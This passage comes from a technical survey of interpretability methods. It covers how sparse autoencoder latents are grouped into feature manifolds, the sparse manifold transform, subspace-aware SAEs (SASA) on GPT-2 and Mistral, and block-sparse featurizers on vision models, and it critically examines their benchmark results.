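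Counting co-occurrences over longer stretches of text can restore some of the missing links, because a message that mentions Monday may well mention Thursday too. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) ran an SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B on 50,000 documents. They counted two latents as co-occurring if both fired anywhere within the same block of 256 tokens. From these counts they computed five measures, including Jaccard similarity and the phi coefficient (the correlation between two yes-or-no variables), and clustered the latents by each.

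The resulting groups were very broad. With two clusters, the method separated latents for code and mathematics from latents for English text. With three, it mainly split the English group into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. Li and colleagues call these groups "lobes", by analogy with the brain. Each lobe groups thousands of latents by topic, so it could contain many manifolds. Longer blocks make it easier to link Monday with Thursday, but they also link Monday with unrelated content in the same block, such as the rest of a work email.

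They also clustered the same latents by cosine similarity, and the two sets of clusters agreed 954 standard deviations more than expected by chance. A classifier could predict a latent's lobe from its decoder direction 74 standard deviations better than from random directions. The phi coefficient gave the closest match. These figures show that the agreement is real, but they don't measure how close it is, because even a weak relationship becomes highly significant across thousands of latents. Still, they suggest that decoder directions are informative. At the scale of topics, latents that fire together tend to have similar decoder directions, even if this fails within a single manifold.

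### The sparse manifold transform

The idea of recovering a continuous shape from a tiled dictionary is older than SAEs for language models. Sparse coding, an earlier method on which SAEs build, learns a dictionary of small oriented edges when trained on photographs. The edges' position, orientation and size vary continuously, so the dictionary tiles a manifold, but its elements are in no particular order. When an edge moves smoothly across a video, activity jumps from one element to the next, so the code looks erratic.

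Chen, Paiton and Olshausen (2018), in *The Sparse Manifold Transform*, used that smoothness to recover the order. If $\alpha_t$ is the sparse code of video frame $t$, they look for a matrix $P$ that makes each frame's position roughly the midpoint between the frames before and after it:

$$P\alpha_t \approx \tfrac{1}{2}P\alpha_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}P\alpha_{t+1}$$

Each column of $P$ gives one dictionary element a position in the new space, and a constraint on $P$ rules out the trivial solution in which every position is zero. Elements that become active one after another as an edge moves end up close together, even if they never fire on the same frame, so the method can group elements that each cover part of the same manifold.

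They demonstrated this on a disc covered by 300 dictionary elements, with points moving across it in straight lines. Two of the 21 learned coordinates gave a point's horizontal and vertical position, and the other 19 made it possible to recover several points at once. On real video, they trained a dictionary of 4,000 elements on patches of 20 by 20 pixels and placed the elements in a 200-dimensional space. For 500 well-fitted elements, the nearest neighbours in this space were more similar in length and orientation than the nearest neighbours by pixels. Pixel similarity corresponds to decoder cosine in an SAE, so Chen and colleagues had already found a case where the use of elements reveals more about a manifold than their appearance does.

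The transform doesn't require a preset number of groups, because it assigns each element a position instead of dividing the elements into communities. It therefore recovers the order of elements within a manifold, which the Ising couplings do not give directly, but separating several manifolds would still take another step.

The sparse manifold transform relies on smooth motion in video, which language lacks, since consecutive tokens don't move gradually from Tuesday to Wednesday. It might work better on the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, putting the latents in order, because the count rises steadily along a line of text. *Minimalistic Unsupervised Learning with the Sparse Manifold Transform* (2022) describes a version that uses neighbouring inputs, in which each input can activate a single dictionary element and nearby elements receive similar coordinates. A researcher could create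 such neighbours for temperature by writing prompts in which it rises one degree at a time, but this requires choosing the concept in advance, which unsupervised grouping is meant to avoid.

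## Subspace-aware sparse autoencoders

A researcher who regroups latents after training has to infer which ones belong together. The alternative is to fix the groups before training and have the SAE switch each group on or off as one unit. Dalili and Mahdavi built such an autoencoder, the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA), and tested it on GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. It keeps more of a concept in one unit than flat SAEs do but reconstructs the activations less well. Some of the tests behind this result use a counting method that favours groups.

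### Sparsity counted by group

An L1 penalty adds up the sizes of all the activations. A group penalty adds up the lengths of the groups instead:

$$\Omega(z) = \sum_g \|z_g\|_2$$

Here $z_g$ is the vector of activations in group $g$. The penalty depends only on the norm of $z_g$, so it is the same for a group with six varying coordinates as for a group with one, if their norms are equal.

This removes the advantage of tiling a circle with many latents. With two latents per axis, the L1 penalty on a circle of radius 1 averages 1.27, and adding atoms can bring it close to 1. If two perpendicular directions form a group, the group penalty is exactly 1 at every point, and adding atoms cannot lower it. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes the resulting code as sparse across concepts and dense within each one.

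Statisticians used this penalty long before SAEs. *Structured sparsity through convex optimization* (2011) traces the group lasso, a regression method that keeps or drops whole sets of variables, to work from 2005 and 2006. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011) notes that researchers typically use such penalties when they already know a suitable partition, for example when several columns encode one categorical variable. Independent subspace analysis, a relative of independent component analysis, looks for subspaces that are independent of one another, though the coordinates within each may be dependent. This is close to Engels and colleagues' idea of an irreducible feature. In signal processing, Eldar and Bölcskei's *Block-Sparsity* (2008) studied a version of orthogonal matching pursuit that picks whole blocks of atoms. They showed that it recovers a signal made of $k$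 blocks in at most $k$ steps if the blocks overlap little enough.

Language model activations are harder to decompose than the data in these classical problems. GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation space can hold at most 128 mutually orthogonal six-dimensional subspaces. The main SASA for that model has 4,096 groups of six, so the groups cannot all be orthogonal. Nobody knows in advance how many dimensions each feature has or which directions belong to it. SASA learns the directions, but the researcher has to choose one group size for all features.

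### One input, step by step

SASA's encoder is a matrix with one block of rows, $E_k$, for each group. Its decoder has a matching block of columns, $D_k$. For an activation vector $h$,

$$a_k(h) = \begin{cases} E_k h & \text{if group } k \text{ is among the } s \text{ longest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_k D_k\, a_k(h)$$

Suppose GPT-2 reads the word "Tuesday" and produces a vector of 768 numbers at layer 7. The encoder turns it into 24,576 numbers in 4,096 groups of six. SASA computes the length of each group, keeps the 20 longest and sets the rest to zero. This selection rule, called Top-s, replaces the group penalty. It leaves 120 non-zero numbers, so L0 is 120. The decoder multiplies each remaining group's six numbers by that group's six decoder columns, which gives a vector in the group's subspace. The reconstruction is the sum of the 20 vectors.

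Suppose two coordinates of one group represent the weekday plane, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). Each day's vector has length 1, so the group's selection doesn't depend on the day, and the two coordinates give the position on the circle. SASA applies no ReLU inside a group, so coordinates can be negative, and two columns are enough for a circle that would take at least three non-negative latents. If Tuesday is present at half strength, both coordinates halve and the angle stays the same. The encoder is linear within an active group, so it can compute this code exactly, which a ReLU encoder generally cannot do when latents tile the circle.

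The training loss has two main parts:

$$\sum_i \|h_i - \hat{h}_i\|_2^2 + \lambda_{dim} \sum_k \|D_k E_k\|_*$$

The matrix $D_k E_k$ maps an input to the group's contribution. Its nuclear norm, written with the star, is the sum of its singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches or shrinks its main directions. A group that copies a plane exactly has a nuclear norm of 2, and one that copies a six-dimensional subspace exactly has a norm of 6. The penalty therefore discourages a group from using more dimensions than its feature needs. Another term revives groups that Top-s rarely selects.

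### The single-group theorem

Dalili and Mahdavi proved that an L1 penalty makes a compact basis unstable, and their main theorem about SASA is the counterpart. It concerns one feature of dimension $d$ whose values are spread evenly over a sphere of radius $t$. Groups are at least $d$ wide, one group is active at a time, and $\lambda_{dim}$ is small enough. Every solution with the lowest possible loss then uses a single group for the whole feature, and that group's map is

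$$D_k E_k = \left(1 - \frac{\lambda_{dim}\, d}{2t^2}\right) P$$

where $P$ is the projection onto the feature's subspace. The theorem doesn't determine which group this is or how the axes inside it are turned, so a single coordinate of a group need not mean anything.

For a circle of radius 1 with $\lambda_{dim} = 0.1$, the best single group shrinks the circle by 10 per cent and has a loss of 0.19. If two groups instead share the circle, each taking the points nearest to one of two perpendicular axes, both groups still need two dimensions because each group's points span the plane. Their lowest combined loss is about 0.33, with nuclear norms that add up to about 2.66, compared with 1.8 for the single group. Without the penalty, both arrangements would have zero loss, so in this setting the preference for one group comes entirely from the nuclear norm.

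The penalty also shrinks rare features more than common ones, because it does not depend on how often Top-s selects a group. A theorem about one feature can't show this effect. If a feature appears in only a fraction $p$ of inputs and the loss is averaged over all inputs, the same calculation gives a shrinkage of $\lambda_{dim} d / (2pt^2)$. A penalty that shrinks a common circle by 1 per cent would shrink an otherwise identical circle that is 50 times rarer by 50 per cent.

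The theorem leaves out superposition, where SASA has to pick several correct groups at once. For that case, Dalili and Mahdavi rely on results from signal processing, including those in *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals* (2009). In the form they use, $s$ active subspaces can be identified if

$$s < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the largest overlap between any two subspaces. Twenty active groups would need every overlap to be below 0.026, and ten would need it below 0.053. In a GPT-2 SASA with ten active groups, they measured the overlaps among the 500 most active groups and found a median of 0.131. Randomly placed subspaces of about that size would overlap by a similar amount in 768 dimensions, so the condition fails even before any features are related.

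The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so SASA may still choose well when it fails. But the classical guarantees also assume that the blocks are known, and they apply to algorithms that choose or revise their blocks over several rounds. SASA learns its encoder and decoder together and selects its blocks in one pass, so whether training reaches the good solution has to be tested experimentally. In a test with a planted circle, sphere and helix, SASA covered each shape with a single group, while flat SAEs tiled the shapes.

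### How much data each design needs

Training data for an SAE is slow to collect because the language model has to produce it. Dalili and Mahdavi measured about 197 seconds to collect a million tokens of activations from Mistral 7B, against about 8 seconds to run the SAE forwards and backwards on them. They argue that SASA needs fewer tokens, and compare two bounds.

For SASA, finding the subspace of one feature amounts to principal component analysis. In an activation space of $D$ dimensions, the estimate is within error $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if the number of samples $n$ satisfies

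$$n \ge 128\, d^2\, \frac{t^2}{\varepsilon^2} \log\frac{2D}{\delta}$$

For a flat SAE that uses one latent per input, they count how many inputs are needed for each of its $N$ atoms to receive at least one. That number is roughly $N \log N$, and by their covering bound $N$ grows as $(t/\varepsilon)^{d-1}$. The SASA bound grows only as $d^2$, which looks like a decisive advantage.

For a circle in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, with an error of 10 per cent of the radius and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the SASA formula gives a requirement of about 530,000 samples. A flat SAE needs 32 atoms at that error, and with about 200 samples each atom will probably receive at least one. At this error, the formulas give SASA the lower sample requirement only for features with about six or more dimensions.

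The two numbers also measure different things: the SASA bound is a sample count that certainly suffices, while the other is a count below which some atom may well have no data. In the theorem's noiseless setting, any two inputs that don't lie on one line through the origin determine the weekday plane exactly, so SASA would need far fewer than 530,000 samples. The comparison is then two samples against about 200, which favours SASA, but only for a feature on its own with no noise.

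The experiments on this point compared SASA with SAEs that other researchers had already published.

| Model | Autoencoder | Columns | Training tokens | L0 | CE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ReLU SAE | 24,576 | 300 million | 60 | 98.0% |
| GPT-2 | SASA | 12,288 | 150 million | 60 | 97.1% |
| Mistral 7B | ReLU SAE | 65,536 | 1 billion | 285 | 94.1% |
| Mistral 7B | SASA | 32,768 | 500 million | 80 | 95.1% |

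The CE score measures how well the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations. It is 100 per cent for the original activations and 0 for all-zero activations. SASA scores slightly worse than the published SAE in GPT-2 and slightly better in Mistral, in both cases after training on half as many tokens. But SASA also differs from the published SAEs in its sparsity rule and dictionary size, so these comparisons can't show that grouping reduced the data needed. A TopK SAE trained on the same reduced number of tokens would be a better control.

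### The matched comparison in GPT-2

Dalili and Mahdavi then trained SASA and three flat designs on the same 300 million tokens at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 24,576 decoder columns. They repeated every run with three random seeds. The main results are for an L0 of 120, which for SASA means 20 active groups of six.

They measured absorption with the first-letter test of Chanin and colleagues and an extension of it to ten families of 4 to 16 related words. Both tests identify the main latents for a concept, then find inputs on which other latents represent the concept in their place. Mean absorption is the share of the concept's direction that the other latents supply. Full absorption counts the inputs on which the main latents don't fire at all.

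| Absorption at L0 = 120 | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letters, mean | 21.7% | 25.3% | 37.5% | 11.3% |
| First letters, full | 22.8% | 21.4% | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| Families, mean | 52.7% | 55.2% | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Families, full | 25.0% | 29.6% | 25.2% | 10.9% |

SASA has about half the absorption of the best flat design in every row of the table. For first letters, though, the table shows the setting that suits SASA best. At an L0 of 60, mean first-letter absorption was 9.1 per cent for BatchTopK and 10.7 per cent for SASA. Across nine combinations of dictionary size and L0, SASA had the lowest mean first-letter absorption in only four, and in two of those its lead was smaller than the variation between seeds. For families, SASA had the lowest mean absorption in all nine, although its lead was only half a percentage point with the largest dictionary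 and highest L0.

Another test examined whether the units that detect a family also indicate which member is present. A simple classifier given one SASA group identified the right member 86.2 per cent of the time, compared with 68.9 per cent when given up to six latents from the best flat SAE. When the classifier could use up to 24 columns, the gap narrowed, with accuracies of 94.8 and 86.7 per cent.

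SASA is weaker in reconstruction and labelling. Its CE score is 98.7 per cent, compared with about 99.7 for the flat SAEs, so it loses roughly four times as much of the model's predictive ability. Automatic labels for its groups predicted activity correctly 83.2 per cent of the time, compared with 86.3 to 88.4 per cent for single latents. The labels describe only the size of a group's contribution, not where in the subspace the input lies.

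The gap in reconstruction comes partly from how the comparison matches the two designs. Both have 120 non-zero values per input, but SASA selects latents in groups, which allows far fewer combinations. There are about $2^{179}$ ways to pick 20 groups out of 4,096, compared with about $2^{1090}$ ways to pick 120 individual latents out of 24,576.

Matching the number of active units gives a different comparison. With 12,288 columns and 20 active groups, SASA had a CE score of 98.5 per cent and a mean family absorption of 25.5 per cent. A Matryoshka SAE of the same size with 30 active latents had a CE score of 98.7 per cent and a family absorption of 26.5 per cent, though its absorption varied by 13 points between seeds. It did about as well as SASA on these two measures with a quarter as many non-zero values. SASA was clearly better only at telling family members apart, scoring 78.2 per cent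 against 52.7 per cent.

SASA's family absorption also rises quickly with the number of active groups. In the larger dictionary, it was 5.5 per cent with 10 active groups, 23.9 per cent with 20 and 45.7 per cent with 40. With 40 groups, full absorption was only 0.8 per cent, so the main groups almost always fired, but other groups supplied nearly half of the family's direction. This looks like dilution across groups instead of latents.

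### Scoring whole groups against single latents

The family test treats each SASA group and each flat SAE latent as one unit. A group has six decoder columns and a latent has one, and this difference affects the score even when every latent fires where it should.

Suppose a flat SAE has one clean latent for each of 16 family members. The first-letter test allows at most ten main latents. If the family test has the same limit, it would leave out six members, and no main latent would fire on their tokens. The test would then report up to 37.5 per cent full absorption for a dictionary that had only divided the family into its members. For SASA, ten main units would include up to 60 columns. High family absorption in a flat SAE is therefore partly a measure of fragmentation, which may be what matters for manifolds but isn't absorption as Chanin and colleagues defined it.

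The member-prediction test is more one-sided, because a unit qualifies only if it fires on at least half of the family's examples. A Tuesday latent fires on about a seventh of weekday tokens, so it can't qualify, although seven such latents, one per day, would identify the day perfectly. The result shows that a SASA group can both detect a family and tell its members apart, but not that the flat SAE has lost the information.

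The first-letter results are less clear-cut, since there the test looks at single coordinates in every design. The test may favour SASA because it counts at most three absorbing latents and requires that together they supply at least 40 per cent of the letter's direction. If a group supplied 60 per cent of the S direction, spread evenly over its six columns, any three of them would supply only 30 per cent. The test would then find no absorption, although it would count a single latent that supplied the same 60 per cent. Another effect works against SASA, because the test can treat columns of the same group as separate latents that absorb one another.

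A fairer comparison would also group the flat SAE's latents. A researcher could cluster them after training into sets of about six, using either the Ising couplings of Bhalla and colleagues or cosine similarity, and score each set as one unit. This would measure how much it helps to fix the groups before training.

### Group width and rank

At a fixed L0, wider groups can each span more dimensions, but fewer of them are active. Dalili and Mahdavi varied the group width in GPT-2, using 12,288 decoder columns. The results below are for an L0 of 120, and the table's last column allows the classifier 24 decoder columns.

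| Group width | Active groups | CE score | First-letter absorption, mean | Family absorption, mean | Family member named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 99.0% | 12.3% | 51.4% | 92.4% |
| 4 | 30 | 98.8% | 14.7% | 36.0% | 95.7% |
| 6 | 20 | 98.5% | 15.1% | 25.5% | 95.7% |
| 8 | 15 | 98.4% | 13.2% | 5.1% | 91.4% |

Wider groups reduce family absorption but slightly harm reconstruction. For first letters, the effect of width on absorption depends on L0. At an L0 of 30, groups of two had about half the absorption of groups of six (7.7 against 14.9 per cent), but at 240 they had more (17.8 against 14.8 per cent). No width is best for everything, as one would expect if some features are lines and others occupy larger subspaces. With groups of two and an L0 of 240, family absorption reached 78.9 per cent, worse than in any of the flat SAEs of that size.

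The same trade-off is clearer in planted data. In the experiment with 256 subspaces, where the number of latents a TopK SAE used for the largest features rose from 31.8 to 646.8, SASA with groups of 16 used 1.0 to 1.2 groups per feature. With groups of eight and half the L0, SASA explained 83 per cent of the variance of the 16-dimensional features, while TopK explained 47 per cent. It did worse than TopK on one-dimensional features, at 91.6 against 99.6 per cent.

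Two details of this experiment may make SASA's result look cleaner than it is. With groups of 16, the dictionary had exactly 256 groups for 256 features, so it had no spare groups to duplicate a feature. The researchers also counted SASA's groups by whether their decoder columns spanned the feature, but counted TopK's latents by how much they contributed to it. If two groups spanned the same subspace and both contributed to reconstructing the feature, the first method could count them as one.

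The nuclear-norm penalty is supposed to compensate for groups that are too wide. To test this, Dalili and Mahdavi planted 128 features of one to eight dimensions and gave SASA 128 groups of width 10. They measured each group's effective rank as the number of singular values needed to reach 90 per cent of the sum of squared singular values. The penalty lowered the average effective rank from 7.1 to 4.2 for groups that matched one-dimensional features, but only from 8.1 to 7.9 for those that matched eight-dimensional features. It also lowered the share of variance explained from 98.3 to 97.2 per cent.

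The penalty therefore brings the ranks closer to the correct values, but a group for a single line still has about four dimensions, so the other three must represent something else. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) reports that blocks in a vision model also use only part of their width.

### Months and weekdays in Mistral

Dalili and Mahdavi counted the units that respond to months in Mistral 7B. They included a unit if it fired on 20 per cent or more of the occurrences of at least one month name and on fewer than 1 per cent of other tokens. The flat SAE had 77 such latents, and SASA had 8 such groups.

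Each group is eight columns wide, so the eight groups have 64 columns, not far below 77. If the flat SAE was the published one, it also had 285 latents active on each token, compared with ten active groups in SASA, so many more of the flat SAE's latents could pass a threshold of one fifth. SASA gives a researcher far fewer objects to inspect, but eight groups for one concept is still a form of fragmentation. A month circle needs only a plane, or three dimensions with intensity, so a single group could hold it.

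Flat SAEs may fragment features less than the covering bound suggests. Dalili and Mahdavi clustered similar decoder directions in SAEs for both models, then divided the number of latents in each cluster by the number of dimensions needed to explain 80 per cent of its variance. The median ratio was 1.67 in Mistral and 2.18 in GPT-2. Unrelated directions would give a ratio of about 1.25, and a basis with separate latents for the positive and negative directions would have 2 latents per dimension. Most clusters are therefore not fine tilings, although the median might not reveal a few large ones that are.

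To test whether the groups affect the model's predictions, the researchers picked two groups at layer 8, the one that best detected months and the one that best detected weekdays. They used prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on", where the model normally repeats the day.

In one test they removed everything inside the group's subspace at the position of the first name. The probability that the model would continue with a month name fell from 86.1 to 40.9 per cent, and for weekdays from 90.0 to 45.2. Removing the subspace of the next-best group for the same concept left the probabilities at 85.9 and 88.1 per cent. Subtracting a random vector of the same length had almost no effect.

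In the other test, they replaced the name with an unrelated noun, such as "lamp", and added a vector made by averaging the group's contribution over many month or weekday names.

| Vector added at twice its normal strength | Chance of a month name | Chance of a weekday name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| From the best group | 78.7% | 80.1% |
| From the next-best group for the concept | 7.2% | 11.3% |
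| From the other concept's group | 7.2% | 8.7% |
| Random direction | 5.9% | 5.9% |

The controls rule out the size of the change as an explanation and show that even another group for the same concept has much less effect. But the experiments test only whether the model names some month, not which one. Averaging over all twelve months also cancels most of the circular structure and leaves a single direction that the months share. An ordinary "month" latent could supply that direction, and the controls don't include one.

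One could test the geometry by changing the coordinates within the weekday group from Monday's to Thursday's and checking whether the model outputs "Thursday". Engels and colleagues did a similar experiment with the plane they recovered from a flat SAE. Without such a test, the steering results show that the groups contain the concept and that the model uses it, but not that the model uses the groups' multidimensional structure.

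### A group for days, months, years and seasons

In GPT-2, Group 1473 fires on days, months, years and seasons. Dalili and Mahdavi contrast this single six-column group with the clusters that Engels and colleagues found, which had 35 latents in total (9 for days, 16 for months and 10 for years). When they plotted the two main components of the group's activations, the categories fell into separate regions.

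Under Engels and colleagues' definition, however, such a group is not one feature. A token usually names a day or a month but not both, so if the two circles lie in separate planes, the month coordinates are zero whenever the token is a day. The group is then a mixture, which the definition excludes. Three separate circles would also fill all six dimensions and leave none for the intensity axes that Engels and colleagues found alongside the circles, so the concepts in Group 1473 must share some directions or lose some detail.

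SASA's training does nothing to stop this kind of merging. Two circles have nuclear norms of 2 each in separate groups and a nuclear norm of 4 together in one group, so the penalty is the same either way. A circle also leaves four of a group's six columns free, and putting a second concept there improves the reconstruction without using another group. If the two concepts often appeared on the same token, merging them would also free a place among the 20 active groups. The single-group theorem can't rule this out, because it covers only one feature.

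The evidence that the group preserves the month circle is weak. The plot of the circle comes from a supervised fit, which finds the linear map that best places the twelve monthly averages at equal intervals around a circle. With six coordinates and twelve points, such a fit would explain about 55 per cent of the variance on average even if the months were arranged at random. The researchers then placed each season by averaging its months. The five passages that activate the group most strongly are all news sentences that mention a weekday, so the group may mainly represent dates in news reports.

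Other groups in the paper are just as broad. One in Mistral responds to cities, countries and continents, and one in GPT-2 responds to sports, championships and awards, which form three separate clusters within the group. These look more like topics than manifolds. In such cases, SASA avoids splitting one concept across many latents but combines several concepts in one group. A label such as "time expressions" would be accurate but would leave out the circle.

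Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that finding a subspace doesn't provide meaningful coordinates within it, and that their analysis often relies on manual inspection. To study the days of the week in Group 1473, a researcher still has to separate them from the months and years, but works with six coordinates instead of thousands of latents.

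## Block-sparse featurizers and other grouped designs

*Structuring Sparsity*, by Thomas Fel and colleagues at Goodfire, also fixes groups before training, in autoencoders for vision models. It introduced block-sparse featurizers (BSFs), which switch whole groups of directions, called blocks, on and off. The simplest version is close to SASA without the nuclear-norm penalty, but Fel and colleagues make a broader claim than Dalili and Mahdavi. They argue that block sparsity is the right assumption whenever activations are sums of points on manifolds, and that visual concepts typically have two to four dimensions. Two researchers at Columbia University then tested BSFs and found that blocks still split some features and merge others.

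### The assumption behind the blocks

Fel and colleagues add one condition to the manifold model of Bhalla and colleagues: each manifold lies in a linear subspace of only $b$ dimensions. A feature is present on an input with probability $p$. When it is present, its coordinates $z_g$ are equally likely to fall anywhere in a ball of radius $R$, and when it is absent they are zero. The activation $x$ is the sum of the features present, plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The most probable coordinates are then the ones that minimise

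$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big\|x - \sum_g D_g^\top z_g\Big\|_2^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active blocks}), \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \log\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\,V\right)$$

The rows of $D_g$ are $b$ perpendicular unit vectors that span the feature's subspace, and $V$ is the volume of the ball. The prior assigns probability $1-p$ to the feature being absent and density $p/V$ to every point of the ball. The log of their ratio is a fixed penalty for each active block, wherever in the block the input lies.

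This derivation shows what to optimise if features come in blocks, but it is not evidence that they do. With $b = 1$, the same steps give an ordinary L0 penalty. The formula also does not determine the penalty's strength, because the volume $V$ depends on the units of the activations.

### Three variants

Searching every combination of blocks for the exact minimum is impractical, so Fel and colleagues propose three approximations. All three have a linear decoder and allow negative coordinates.

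The vanilla BSF learns its encoder and decoder separately and keeps the $k$ blocks with the longest coordinate vectors. The Grassmannian BSF, named after the set of all subspaces of a given dimension, requires the directions in each block to stay perpendicular and of length one. Its encoder is the transpose of its decoder, multiplied by one learned number $\gamma$:

$$z_g = \gamma D_g x, \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_{g \,\in\, \text{top } k} D_g^\top z_g$$

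The length of $z_g$ then equals the length of the vector that the block adds to the reconstruction, so the selection rule compares the blocks' actual contributions. In the vanilla version, the directions in a block need not be perpendicular, so the two lengths can differ. The group lasso BSF gives each block a threshold, removes the block if its length is below the threshold, and otherwise shortens it by the threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, a block of length 1 shrinks to 0.8 and keeps its direction.

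Goodfire's released code differs from this description in two ways. According to *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026), the Grassmannian code learns one multiplier per block, and the group lasso code keeps surviving blocks at full length. The released group lasso therefore avoids the shrinkage that the textbook method causes.

### A colour circle in one block

Suppose a vision model represents hue as a circle of radius 1, with red at 0 degrees, green at 120 and blue at 240. A two-dimensional Grassmannian block spans the circle's plane, with one direction pointing at red and the other at 90 degrees. With $\gamma = 1$, the encoder takes the dot product of a blue patch's vector with each direction and gets the coordinates (−0.5, −0.87). As with the weekdays in a SASA group, the length is 1 for every hue, so the same block activates equally strongly for the whole circle. If the block is selected,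 the decoder adds −0.5 times the red direction and −0.87 times the other, which recovers the blue vector exactly, apart from rounding.

Block-sparse featurizers (BSFs) use signed coordinates. A ReLU would set both of blue's coordinates to zero, and the block would stay off for the quarter of the circle where both coordinates are negative.

As in SASA, the axes inside a block are arbitrary. Turning both directions by 30 degrees would change blue's coordinates to (−0.87, −0.5) but leave its length and reconstruction the same. Fel and colleagues therefore compute the principal components of a block's contributions and measure positions along them. For a perfect circle, these axes are also arbitrary, because the points vary equally in every direction.

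Superposition still causes errors. If another active feature adds 0.2 along the red direction, blue's coordinates become (−0.3, −0.87) and its apparent hue shifts by about 11 degrees.

### Recovering planted manifolds

The researchers tested the three BSFs on 128 planted features in a 128-dimensional space. Half were single lines and half were curved shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices. Each input was a noiseless sum of four features. They matched each feature to the block that best predicted its presence and measured how much of its variance that block alone reconstructed. For the flat SAE, they used the restricted $R^2$, allowing as many latents as the feature has dimensions.

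| Featurizer | Mean $R^2$ per feature | After changes |
|---|---|---|
| Three BSFs | 0.93 to 0.97 | |
| Flat TopK SAE | 0.53 | |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Best possible | 0.99 | |

Splitting a signed basis over opposite latents lowers the restricted $R^2$ of ordinary SAEs. The flat SAE in this test also allowed negative activations, so this splitting cannot explain its low score.

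SMixAE, which Francel proposed in 2026 to find manifolds in language models, contains many small encoders called experts. Each expert passes the input through a rectifier and compresses it to a few coordinates, and the autoencoder keeps the experts with the longest coordinate vectors across a batch. Fel and colleagues removed the rectifier and selected experts separately for each input, which raised the score to 0.85. They made both changes together, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing the rectifier.

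The mixture of factor analysers, from Shafran and colleagues, fails for a different reason. It divides activation space into regions and assumes that each activation comes from one of them. When the region is uncertain, it averages across regions, so, like dictionaries of landmark points, it can't reproduce sums of several features. Fel and colleagues kept the learned subspaces but added their contributions together, and recovery rose to 0.88, so the subspaces were useful even though the model's assumption was wrong.

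### How many dimensions visual concepts use

For real activations, the researchers used DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, which represents each patch of an image as 768 numbers. They trained 288 featurizers, varying the block size from 1 to 32 dimensions, the number of blocks from 4,096 to 32,768, and the number of active blocks per patch from 8 to 64. Reconstruction improved whenever any of these three settings increased, so the researchers couldn't use it to identify the best block size.

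The researchers first measured how much error the activations can tolerate by rounding them more and more coarsely. Simple classifiers could recognise and outline objects almost as well when $R^2$ had fallen to about 0.8, but estimating depth required about 0.9. They then counted the bits needed to describe an activation to within that error, including the bits for which blocks are active, their coordinates, the part of the activation the blocks leave unexplained, and a share of the dictionary.

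At an $R^2$ of 0.8, the Grassmannian BSF gave shorter descriptions than a flat SAE at every dictionary width and sparsity, and its best block size was two to four. The vanilla BSF's best size was one to three, and a block of size one is a flat latent. Fel and colleagues say the minima are shallow and that only the general direction of the result is reliable.

Choosing whole blocks can save bits, as in SASA, because there are fewer combinations to specify. In the comparisons across block sizes, however, the flat SAE had as many latents as the BSF had blocks, and as many active latents as the BSF had active blocks. Identifying the active units therefore takes the same number of bits for both, so the BSF's advantage in these comparisons comes from explaining more of the activation with its extra coordinates.

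The claim about two to four dimensions comes from the stable rank, which compares the total variation of a block's coordinates with the variation along their main direction. It levelled off near 3 even in blocks of 16. The same study also measured the effective rank, which gives more weight to directions with less variation. By that measure, vanilla and Grassmannian blocks of 16 used about 60 to 66 per cent of their width, or roughly ten dimensions, while group lasso blocks used about 17 per cent, or fewer than three. The estimated dimension of a visual concept therefore depends on both the measure and the featurizer.

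### Curves, light and pretzels

In Inception-v1, each curve-detecting neuron responds to a narrow range of orientations, and flat SAE latents fill the gaps between those ranges. A single 16-dimensional Grassmannian block, by contrast, stayed active for every orientation and reconstructed all of the curves.

The researchers rotated a synthetic curve through a full turn and separated the block's response into parts that repeat once, twice or three times per turn. These parts accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variation. When they gave the block a noisy signal that repeated only once per turn, each of the two faster parts accounted for about 0.04 per cent. The faster parts therefore come from Inception-v1. But any ring of narrowly tuned neurons produces such parts, so their presence doesn't show that the network uses them separately.

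Inception-v1's neurons, like the SAE latents for curves, divide the circle into pieces. Fel and colleagues therefore go too far in this example when they call the many latents an artefact of the method rather than a property of the network.

To find blocks in DINOv3 that track lighting, researchers rendered twelve objects under a moving virtual sun. One block tracked brightness on all twelve objects, and another tracked the amount of shadow on all twelve. The length of the brightness block followed the true brightness at every height of the sun. This is good evidence that the block represents light, but a single latent's activation could also follow brightness.

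*Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, by Fel, Kowal and Byun, gives examples that do need internal coordinates. Positions in one block run from the bottom of an arch to its top, and positions in another run from the wrist to the fingertips of a hand holding an object. In SDXL, an image generator, the researchers moved through a 16-dimensional "pretzel" block and got pretzels with different twists and braids. They showed the generated images but did not measure how this compares to steering with flat latents.

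Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity will be a poor match for language or video, where structure unfolds over time. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) extends BSFs to models that control robots. It also explains why a block's coordinates must switch on together. If each could switch on alone, the length of the block would no longer measure the presence of one feature, and the block would split into ordinary latents.

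### Blocks that split and merge features

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, by Alexandru-Iulius Jerpelea and Amith Ananthram, also groups the flat SAE's latents after training, a comparison the SASA experiments lacked. The planted data again had 64 lines and 64 curved shapes, with four of these features in each input. The BSF was Grassmannian, with 256 three-dimensional blocks and four active at a time. The features appeared independently in one version of the data, while in the other some tended to appear together.

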